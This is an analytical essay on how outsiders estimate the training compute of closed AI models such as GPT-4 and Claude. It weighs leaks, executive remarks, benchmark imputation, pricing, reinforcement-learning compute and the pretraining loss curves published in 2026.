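Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. He was in a position to know, but "cost" could mean several things. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the final run cost about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it. They put the hardware cost at about $90 million including experiments and other development work, and the price of buying the whole cluster at about $800 million.

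The amount of compute that $100 million implies depends on which meaning is used. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of $40 million, a $100 million run would have taken 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scaling from the $90 million figure gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and scaling from the price of the cluster gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest, and each is only a minimum because the stated figure was "more than" $100 million.

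Altman was most likely talking about the whole project. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, and most of the rest went on staff. If hardware cost $90 million, the project cost roughly $140 million to $190 million, which fits the remark. But the remark would also fit if GPT-4 had used considerably more or less compute. Cottier and colleagues worked from Epoch AI's database, so their costs can't be used to test its compute estimate independently.

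### Inflection's 40 percent

The AI company Inflection gave the only public comparison by a rival developer. It reported that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and later that Inflection-2.5 had used "40% of the compute" of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. If the newer model used at least as much compute as the older one, GPT-4 took at least:

1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

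This minimum is 19 percent above Epoch AI's figure, and rounding could explain the difference. If Inflection rounded to the nearest ten percent, the true share could have been from 35 to 45 percent. If the 1.0 × 10²⁵ was also rounded, the minimum could be anywhere from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

The calculation also assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2. Epoch AI bases this on the newer model's better scores on a range of tests, but better data or training methods can also raise scores. Inflection also never explained how it knew GPT-4's compute, and the leak was already public by then. If Inflection calculated the 40 percent from the leaked total, Inflection-2.5 used 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Inflection-2, and the 40 percent provides no evidence about GPT-4's compute.

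### OpenAI's silence

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft was known to have confirmed GPT-4's training compute. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seemed a good opportunity for confirmation, because witnesses testify under oath and the parties have to produce internal documents. The case went to trial in 2026, and a jury rejected Musk's claims that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

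OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to tens of billions of dollars in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). His testimony is better evidence than an anonymous leak, but the figures cover everything OpenAI spent on computing in a year, so they can't be converted into the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. The trial exhibits may contain a GPT-4 figure that reporters didn't mention.

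### Testing a leak or remark

The weight a leak or executive remark deserves depends partly on whether the source knew the true figure, what exactly the stated figure measured, whether other people's estimates were already circulating, what the source stood to gain, and whether outsiders can recompute the figure.

| Evidence | Did the speaker know? | What did it measure? | Were estimates already public? | Possible gain | Can outsiders recompute it? |
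|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis report | Through unnamed sources | Training compute, perhaps without image training | A total was, but not the parameters and tokens | Subscribers and reputation | Yes, but utilisation was probably derived |
| Huang's slide | Probably, as a supplier | Total parameters | Yes | Sales of new chips | No |
| Altman's remark | Yes | An undefined cost | Matters little, since he had the real figure | An impression of scale | Only by assuming what "cost" meant |
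| Inflection's ratio | Unclear | Compute relative to GPT-4's | Yes | A reputation for efficiency | Only with a figure for Inflection-2.5 |

A vague statement is of little use even when the speaker is well informed. Altman had the best access of anyone in the table, but his remark contains the least information about compute. SemiAnalysis, with only indirect access, gave enough detail for others to find inconsistencies.

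A speaker's interests are most useful when they suggest which way a figure might be wrong. Inflection wanted to show that it could nearly match GPT-4 with much less compute, so any exaggeration would have lowered the percentage of GPT-4's compute that it reported using and made the implied total for GPT-4 too high. SemiAnalysis had a commercial reason to publish something striking, but no obvious reason to prefer a high total to a low one. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's remarks about the cost of Claude and to Musk's counts of xAI's GPUs.

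### Whether to treat the figure as ground truth

There is good reason to take the leak seriously, because SemiAnalysis probably had informants who knew something about GPT-4. In January 2023, before the model came out, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) argued that dense models were reaching a practical limit and offered to explain which techniques GPT-4 would use to get past it. Hotz, the July report and Huang's slide all later pointed to a mixture of experts.

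Analysts may also learn more from a plausible leak about a secretive company than from another exact figure for an open model, whose training compute is easier to estimate anyway.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it may come from very few people. Hotz, Chintala and SemiAnalysis could all have heard the same account, and Huang and Inflection spoke after it had spread. OpenAI's failure to deny the figures is almost no evidence that they are right, because the company had already refused to discuss the subject and would probably have stayed silent even if they were wrong. No named source has said that OpenAI's own records show 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

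The leaked total is probably right to within a factor of about two. The clues available in March 2023 pointed to between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.3 × 10²⁵, and none of the later remarks clearly contradicts that range. This is enough to show that McAleese's original forecast of 5.63 × 10²⁴ was too low, but not to confirm that Epoch AI's estimate was off by only 2 percent or to say whether the combined Metaculus forecast of 1.3 × 10²⁵ was a clear miss.

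## Inferring compute from test scores, costs and prices

The GPT-4 leak was unusual. For most closed models, outsiders have never learned the parameters, tokens or chip-hours, even second-hand, so they estimate compute from test scores, prices, response speeds and the occasional remark about training costs. Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores for seven of the 33 models in its mid-2025 list, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For two more, it combined scores with hardware details. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it started from the training cost.

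### From scores to compute

Benchmark imputation means inferring a model's training compute from its test scores, using other models whose compute outsiders already know. Epoch AI's procedure is:

1. Collect scores on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Do this both for models with known compute and for the models in question.
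2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve through the known models that relates compute to score.
3. Find the point on the curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the answers from the different tests.

The curve is S-shaped because very weak models all score near the bottom of a test and very strong ones near the top. A simple version is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

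Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50 percent, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x turns a score back into compute:

x = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

If k is 1, ten times the compute raises a score from 50 to 73 percent. A model that scores 51 percent instead of 50 then appears to have used 10 percent more compute, while one that scores 96 percent instead of 95 appears to have used 71 percent more. Tests on which the best models score close to 100 percent therefore give poor estimates, although taking the median limits the effect of any one test.

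Developers also get different scores from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI expected the closed models to be more efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, so it used only known models that scored at least as well for their compute as Llama 3 did. This lowers the estimates, because efficient models need less compute to reach a given score. Epoch AI left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores may depend on compute differently.

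Video generators have no standard tests, so Epoch AI judged their training compute from which outputs people preferred and how much hardware each developer had. Viewers preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta had trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that Sora and Veo 2 had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but gave no figure for either. That conclusion would be wrong if the two models were better because of OpenAI's and Google's training methods rather than more compute.

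### Testing the method on known models

Epoch AI tested benchmark imputation by leaving out a model with known compute, fitting the curves to the others, and estimating the missing figure from its scores. It also left out the whole Llama 3 family at once, which produced the last three rows here:

| Model estimated | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
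| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The method needs no inside information, and its average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. If the estimate is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an average error would mean the true value is about 1.4 × 10²⁵ or 6.6 × 10²⁵, and an error at the top of the interval would mean it is 6 × 10²⁴ or 1.5 × 10²⁶.

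Estimating compute this way is harder in practice than in this test. The largest model with known compute used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so estimates for larger models require extending the curve beyond the data. All the models in the test also came from developers that publish their training details.

Benchmark imputation's largest error, for DeepSeek-V2, is probably the best guide to how well the method would work on Claude. DeepSeek got unusually high scores from very little compute, so Epoch AI's curves overestimated how much it had used. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. If that belief is correct, benchmark imputation will tend to overestimate Claude's training compute for the same reason.

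### Why newer models look too large

Training methods improve across the whole industry, so the compute needed for any given score keeps falling. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 did better on two tests than older models with the same training compute. An analyst who compares a new model with old ones therefore finds how much compute the score would have taken with the old methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, and the new model is t years younger than the ones on the curve, then:

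overestimate ≈ gᵗ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, curves that are six months out of date give estimates 2.4 times too high, which is more than the average error in Epoch AI's test. Curves based on models from mid-2024 would give an estimate roughly 65 times too high for a model released in November 2026.

Epoch AI's test couldn't detect this bias, because all the models in it came out between April and September 2024. Epoch AI did recognise the problem, and declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from test scores because the model came out later than most of the others Epoch AI listed, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

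An analyst could try to correct for progress by dividing the estimate by gᵗ, where g is the yearly progress factor and t is the number of years between the curve and the model. But g is uncertain, and measuring it properly requires the compute of recent models, which developers no longer publish. If g could be anywhere from three to six, that alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of four for a model two years newer than the curve.

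### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4.5

Google has never disclosed the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of late 2023. In February 2024, Epoch AI's estimate was about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the background notes of a Metaculus question. The estimate in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, lower by a factor of 1.8.

The newer figure combines test scores with imprecise evidence about the hardware. SemiAnalysis had suggested about 57,000 of Google's TPUv4 chips, and The Information had reported 77,000. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ or 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations a month, respectively, so the total depends mainly on how long Google trained the model.

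Epoch AI's written notes gave a range of three to six months, but its code used one to six. The code's range produced a hardware estimate of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the range in the notes would have produced about 10²⁶. That difference is almost as large as the whole revision. Without a figure from Google, there is no way to tell whether the revision made Epoch AI's estimate more accurate.

Epoch AI inferred its figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from test scores, and the figure is hard to reconcile with other entries in the same list. In its entry for Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with xAI's Grok-3 as "next-generation" models on a larger scale, yet it lists Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about seven times as much. Either the two models were not of similar scale, or the test scores led Epoch AI to greatly underestimate GPT-4.5's compute, which would be the opposite of the usual bias.

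### From training cost

A training cost can be converted into compute through the hardware formula, with the money standing in for chip-hours:

training compute ≈ cost ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

DeepSeek valued the training of V3 at about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, and with H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, $1 million buys:

500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP

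To convert a training cost into compute, an analyst has to guess the rental price, the type of chip and the utilisation. The stated cost must also cover only the training run, which can be unclear, as Altman's remark about GPT-4 shows. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI used the rates of Scaleway, a cloud provider, to convert a known training cost into an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Mistral negotiated half that price, the same money bought twice as much compute.

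Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the few models for which outsiders can compare a cost with an estimate from test scores. Dario Amodei said that it cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI estimated from test scores that training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $50 million at the rates above. This is consistent with Amodei's statement, but his phrase is vague enough to fit a wide range of other estimates. If it covers anything from $20 million to $90 million, the model took between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same rates.

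### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Ethan Mollick's article evidently treated it as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Anthropic corrected this and added that future models would be much bigger. Willison reproduced the correction on 2 March.

Anthropic's denial fits the cost it gave, a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $140 million. To get that much compute for $50 million, Anthropic would have had to rent H100s for about 70 cents an hour.

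Epoch AI used the correction to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a central figure of 3.4 × 10²⁵. If the central figure is right, 10²⁶ was about three times too high. The top of Epoch AI's range is about nine times the bottom, even though the estimate draws on a company statement about a named model. The correction can't be used to test the estimate, because the estimate is based on it.

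Figures on pretraining loss that Anthropic released much later help explain why the model looked bigger than it was. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026), and a lower loss is better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Over the same three models, scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

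Equal loss doesn't prove equal compute, since better data can also lower the loss. But nothing in these figures suggests that Anthropic had scaled up pretraining, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) presents the rising scores as an effect of reinforcement learning. An analyst who relied on scores alone would have concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took considerably more compute than 3.5. Epoch AI estimated compute from cost instead, and its figure for 3.7 was slightly lower than its figure for 3.5.

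### From price and speed

Companies that sell access to a model publish a price per million tokens, and bigger models cost more to run. Processing an input token takes about two operations per active parameter, because serving a model requires only the forward pass. An analyst can therefore estimate the number of active parameters by subtracting a guessed profit margin from the price, converting the remaining cost into chip-hours and then into operations per token, and dividing by two.

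Vladimir Nesov worked in the other direction for Claude Opus 4.8, from a guess of 650 billion active parameters to Anthropic's margin. At that size, the model would need 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to process a million input tokens. Nesov assumed that Anthropic ran it on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips at 60 percent utilisation, so the work would take 0.46 chip-hours and cost about $0.57. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens, which implies a margin of 89 percent.

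An analyst who started from the $5 price and assumed a margin of 80 percent would have got a cost of $1.00 and about 1.1 trillion active parameters. The error then grows on the way to training compute, because the price contains no information about training tokens. Analysts usually assume that a developer used some fixed number of tokens, r, for each active parameter, N:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × (r × N) = 6 × r × N²

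Because N is squared, the 1.75-fold difference in parameters becomes a threefold difference in compute. The value of r is also a guess. A developer can train a fairly small model on far more text than usual so that it will be cheap to serve, and an estimate of its training compute based on its price will then be too low.

Response speed has similar problems as evidence of model size. When a model writes text, the chips usually spend more time reading its parameters and stored intermediate results from memory than doing arithmetic, so a smaller model tends to answer faster. Anthropic charged a third as much for Opus 4.5 as for Opus 4.1, and the newer model also ran faster. A smaller model would explain both changes, but Nesov thought that Anthropic might instead have moved a model of the same size to better hardware.

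### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which gave outsiders their best chance so far to check estimates of Claude's training compute. Some of these models set new capability records, and many used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as 机器之心 reported.

According to backslashN, McCandlish said that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If it covered only pretraining, the statement would be much weaker, because Anthropic could have kept pretraining below 10²⁶ FLOP and used as much compute again on later stages. Estimates of pretraining alone were also further off than a comparison with this figure suggests, since pretraining must have used less compute than the total.

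Nesov's guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models covered only pretraining. After the statement, Nesov thought that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that Opus 5.0 might have too. If so, the guess was more than three times the actual figure.

The reply to backslashN is useful because Nesov explains which assumptions had to change. Besides switching from 8-bit to 16-bit training, Nesov reduced the number of active parameters and halved the number of training tokens for each one:

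| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Implied training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Nesov's original guess at the model size had seemed consistent with prices. It implied an overall margin of 83 to 84 percent on Opus 4.8, and SemiAnalysis had put the margin at more than 80 percent. A smaller model would be cheaper to run and should have had a higher margin, but Nesov kept the margin realistic by reducing the assumed efficiency of the chips that serve the model from 60 or 70 percent to about 40 percent. Both versions fit the price, although their training compute differs by a factor of four.

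The mistake also affected Nesov's estimates for other Claude models, because they relied on the same assumptions. Nesov had expected Anthropic's next big pretraining run, planned for January 2027, to use 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but cut this to 1.5 × 10²⁷ after the statement, another fourfold reduction.

The revised figures may still be wrong, because Anthropic gave no lower limit. If one of these Opus models took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Nesov's first guess was 15 times too high and the second is nearly four times too high.

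The statement doesn't cover Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, so it doesn't show that Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that model is also an overestimate. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had taken between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It thought that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, had probably taken between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, half of that range lies below 10²⁶.

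The statement would be indirect evidence about Opus 4 if Anthropic had built one of its 2026 models on Opus 4's pretraining run. Nesov had guessed that Opus 4.8 was built this way. The evidence is doubtful because Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens when it moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, which may mean that it pretrained a new model.

Anthropic was not a neutral source, since a claim to need less compute than outsiders think is flattering and supported Kaplan's argument that compute is a poor measure of capability. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors, and Anthropic was proposing a lower legal threshold that it expected to affect its own models more than most. There is no obvious reason to think the claim is false.

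### What "most" leaves open

"Most" refers to the number of models, regardless of size, so a company that releases ten models in a year can truthfully say that most were below a limit even if the four largest were above it. Anthropic's 2026 releases included Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as the much more capable Fable 5.2. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

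A model can set a record without being the largest, so Anthropic's remark that some of these models advanced the frontier narrows the possibilities less than it seems to. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 on Anthropic's index in September, according to 机器之心, while Fable 5.1, the best Fable model then available, had scored 174.6.

The statement also doesn't cover models Anthropic hasn't released. The company's charts include three of these, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, and was the most capable model Anthropic was using internally.

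It is also unclear how Anthropic counts the compute for a model that builds on an earlier one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic sometimes continues pretraining an existing model, or trains a model partly on the outputs of a bigger one. The total for such a model could include all of the earlier compute or only what Anthropic added. Amodei ruled out the second practice for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when he said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. Neither 机器之心 nor IT之家 reports a similar assurance for the 2026 models.

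## Why reasoning models are harder to estimate

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, so an estimate that ignored the later stages was at most 10 percent too low. That changed after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in late 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The compute used in this stage has no fixed relation to the model's size or the amount of text used in pretraining, and a developer can build several reasoning models on one pretrained base.

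### Compute spent on attempts

In pretraining the model reads text that the developer has collected. In reinforcement learning the model writes most of the text itself. It makes many attempts at each problem, a program or another model marks them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six more:

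reinforcement learning compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 5 million problems and generates 10,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 800 billion tokens, and this stage of training takes 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if the developer released the weights, outsiders could confirm only the number of parameters. An analyst who knew each of the four inputs to within a factor of two could be wrong by a factor of 16, though a factor of four is more typical if the errors are independent.

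The multiplier of eight is also uncertain. If the developer discards half the attempts without training on them, the average falls to five. The formula also leaves out scoring the attempts, which may require a separate large model. Epoch AI points out that current rules for counting compute omit reward models, which developers train to score another model's answers.

Chip-hours are a less reliable guide to compute for reasoning training than for pretraining, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when a model is generating text. If a run spent half its hours training at 40 percent utilisation and half generating text at 10 percent, its average would be 25 percent. An analyst who assumed 40 percent throughout would overestimate the compute by a factor of 1.6.

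Only a few estimates exist of how much compute developers have spent on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's best guess is that reinforcement learning for o1 took less than 10 percent as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, it estimated that reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. That estimate probably comes from the same calculation as Epoch AI's $1 million cost estimate for R1. If so, DeepSeek's later cost figure of $294,000 would reduce the share to about 6 percent.

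Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. One tenfold increase would have taken reasoning training from just under 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute to nearly 100 percent, and OpenAI released o3 about four months after the full version of o1. Some analysts think xAI came close to using equal compute for the two stages with Grok 4 in July 2025.

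This growth can't be reliably extrapolated further. Tenfold growth every five months is about 250-fold a year, while tenfold growth every three months is 10,000-fold. According to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's researchers also expected the growth to slow within about a year. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that limit covers both stages together, so it doesn't show how the compute was split between them.

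### Where a training run begins

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so R1's training compute could mean either the small amount added to V3 or the total for both. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as a single model. The choice matters most when someone adds up a company's training compute. If a developer releases five models built on one base that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, adding their full totals counts the base's compute five times, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

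Outsiders often don't know which models share a base. DeepSeek explained how R1 related to V3, but OpenAI didn't say which model o1 was built on. Epoch AI assumed it was GPT-4o and acknowledged that this was uncertain. Continued pretraining makes shared bases harder to identify, because the result looks like a new model to outsiders even if most of its compute was used to train an earlier release.

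Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", creates a larger ambiguity. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Including the teacher's training would make DistilBERT's compute total about 34 times as large. Meta used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models, whose teacher was the much larger Behemoth.

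Developers also train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's Phi-4, generating this synthetic data with GPT-4o accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its totals, while the AI Act's recital includes it. Figures for Phi-4 could therefore differ by a quarter to a third depending on the definition.

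### Higher scores without more training

Reasoning models also undermine benchmark imputation. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA, and o1 at its "high" setting scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, their scores were 50 and 95 percent. With the S-shaped curve from the previous section and a steepness of k = 1, the GPQA scores imply that o1 took 19 times as much training compute as GPT-4o, and the MATH scores imply 880 times as much. Epoch AI's best guess is that the real increase was less than 10 percent.

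Reasoning models such as o1 improved partly through reinforcement learning and partly by writing for longer before answering. The extra writing uses compute for each question but adds nothing to training compute. Because users can choose how long o1 reasons, one trained model can have several scores, and each would give a different estimate of its training compute. Access to tools has a similar effect, and o3 scored much better with tools than without.

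Fitting a separate curve to reasoning models is difficult because very few have known training compute, and their scores keep improving for reasons unrelated to the base model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily applies to closed models. If it does, about half the progress in their scores came from something other than a better base model.

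The timing of Epoch AI's test also makes benchmark imputation look too accurate. The best score on Epoch's index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. All the models in the test predate o1's full release, so the average error of 2.2 applies to the last models before the reasoning generation.

### Missing figures for the largest models

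Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has no compute figure for o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes them because of their performance and the hardware available to OpenAI and Google. Grouping all 33 models by the year in which their developers released or announced them gives a rough measure of the decline:

| Year | Models | With a compute figure | With a "High-precision" figure |
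|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 1 (25%) |
| 2024 | 17 | 14 (82%) | 5 (29%) |
| 2025, to about mid-year | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3 (25%) |

The share of models with any training compute figure fell sharply, but the share with a good one was low from the start. The decline was mostly in rough estimates, such as those made by benchmark imputation for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even the three good figures for 2025 include a preliminary one for Behemoth, which Meta was still training.

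Reasoning explains only part of the fall. All eight models without a figure came from OpenAI or Google. Three of them are video generators, and Epoch AI cited reasoning as the obstacle only for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the video generators, the share with a figure fell from 14 of 15 in 2024 to seven of 11 in 2025. With so few models, one more disclosure would change the 2025 share by nine percentage points.

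Notable models as a whole don't show the same decline. In 2023 Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of 70 notable base models, or 63 percent. By extending the growth rates since 2010, it projected that it would have figures for 61 of 88 in 2025 and 140 of 155, or 90 percent, in 2030. These projections assume that developers will keep disclosing as they did when academic groups and open publication were more important.

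No comparable yearly share is available for 2026. The closest substitute is the sample in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, where fewer than a third of the closed systems had a figure.

### The published loss curves

In November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes using loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Kaplan replied on 4 December with the equivalent curve for Claude.

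Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that a model's loss on a test text is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47 percent.

The table sets OpenAI's losses beside the same models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, as 机器之心 reports them:

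| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, which is good evidence that they share a base model, as Epoch AI had guessed more than a year earlier. The small difference for o3 might reflect measurement noise or a little more pretraining. The table also shows that o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 despite having a weaker base, so a model's score is a misleading guide to the strength of its base.

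OpenAI's chart had dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka wanted to see it with training FLOP there instead. To convert a loss into FLOP without that version, an analyst has to assume how quickly loss falls as compute rises. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would take 43 times the compute if each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 10 percent, but about 2,300 times if each lowers it by 5 percent.

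Better training methods add to the uncertainty. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the rate mentioned earlier, it would have risen 88-fold in the two and a half years between these models, which is more than enough to explain the 43-fold figure without any extra compute.

The same problem affects the most striking feature of OpenAI's curve, its steeper fall since early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI may have started much larger pretraining runs. But it measured the loss on its own code, so it could also have lowered the loss by training on more or better code.

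Measurement problems could also distort the curve. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Tokens that cover more text are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact. The blog's author doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested on only a small amount of text.

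The loss on Claude's curve falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. These losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but the two sets can't be compared because, as Faisal reports, each company used its own test data and units. Even within one company, loss is an unreliable guide to size. Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243, slightly lower than Fable 5.1's 0.248, although Fable is Anthropic's largest line of models.

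Loss could become a worse guide if regulators limited it. Kaplan argued that developers could make it look higher at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) near the end of pretraining. They could also move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, which would blur the boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning that the measure depends on.

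### GPT-5 and the cost of experiments

The curve allows a check on a surprising conclusion Epoch AI argued for in 2025, that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and continuing that trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5.

Because OpenAI gave no figure, Epoch AI based its case on the company's incentives and constraints. It argued that reinforcement learning offered larger gains per unit of compute, and that scaling up both stages would have delayed the release despite pressure from competitors. OpenAI also had a limited supply of chips. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI also needed those GPUs to serve users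 and run experiments.

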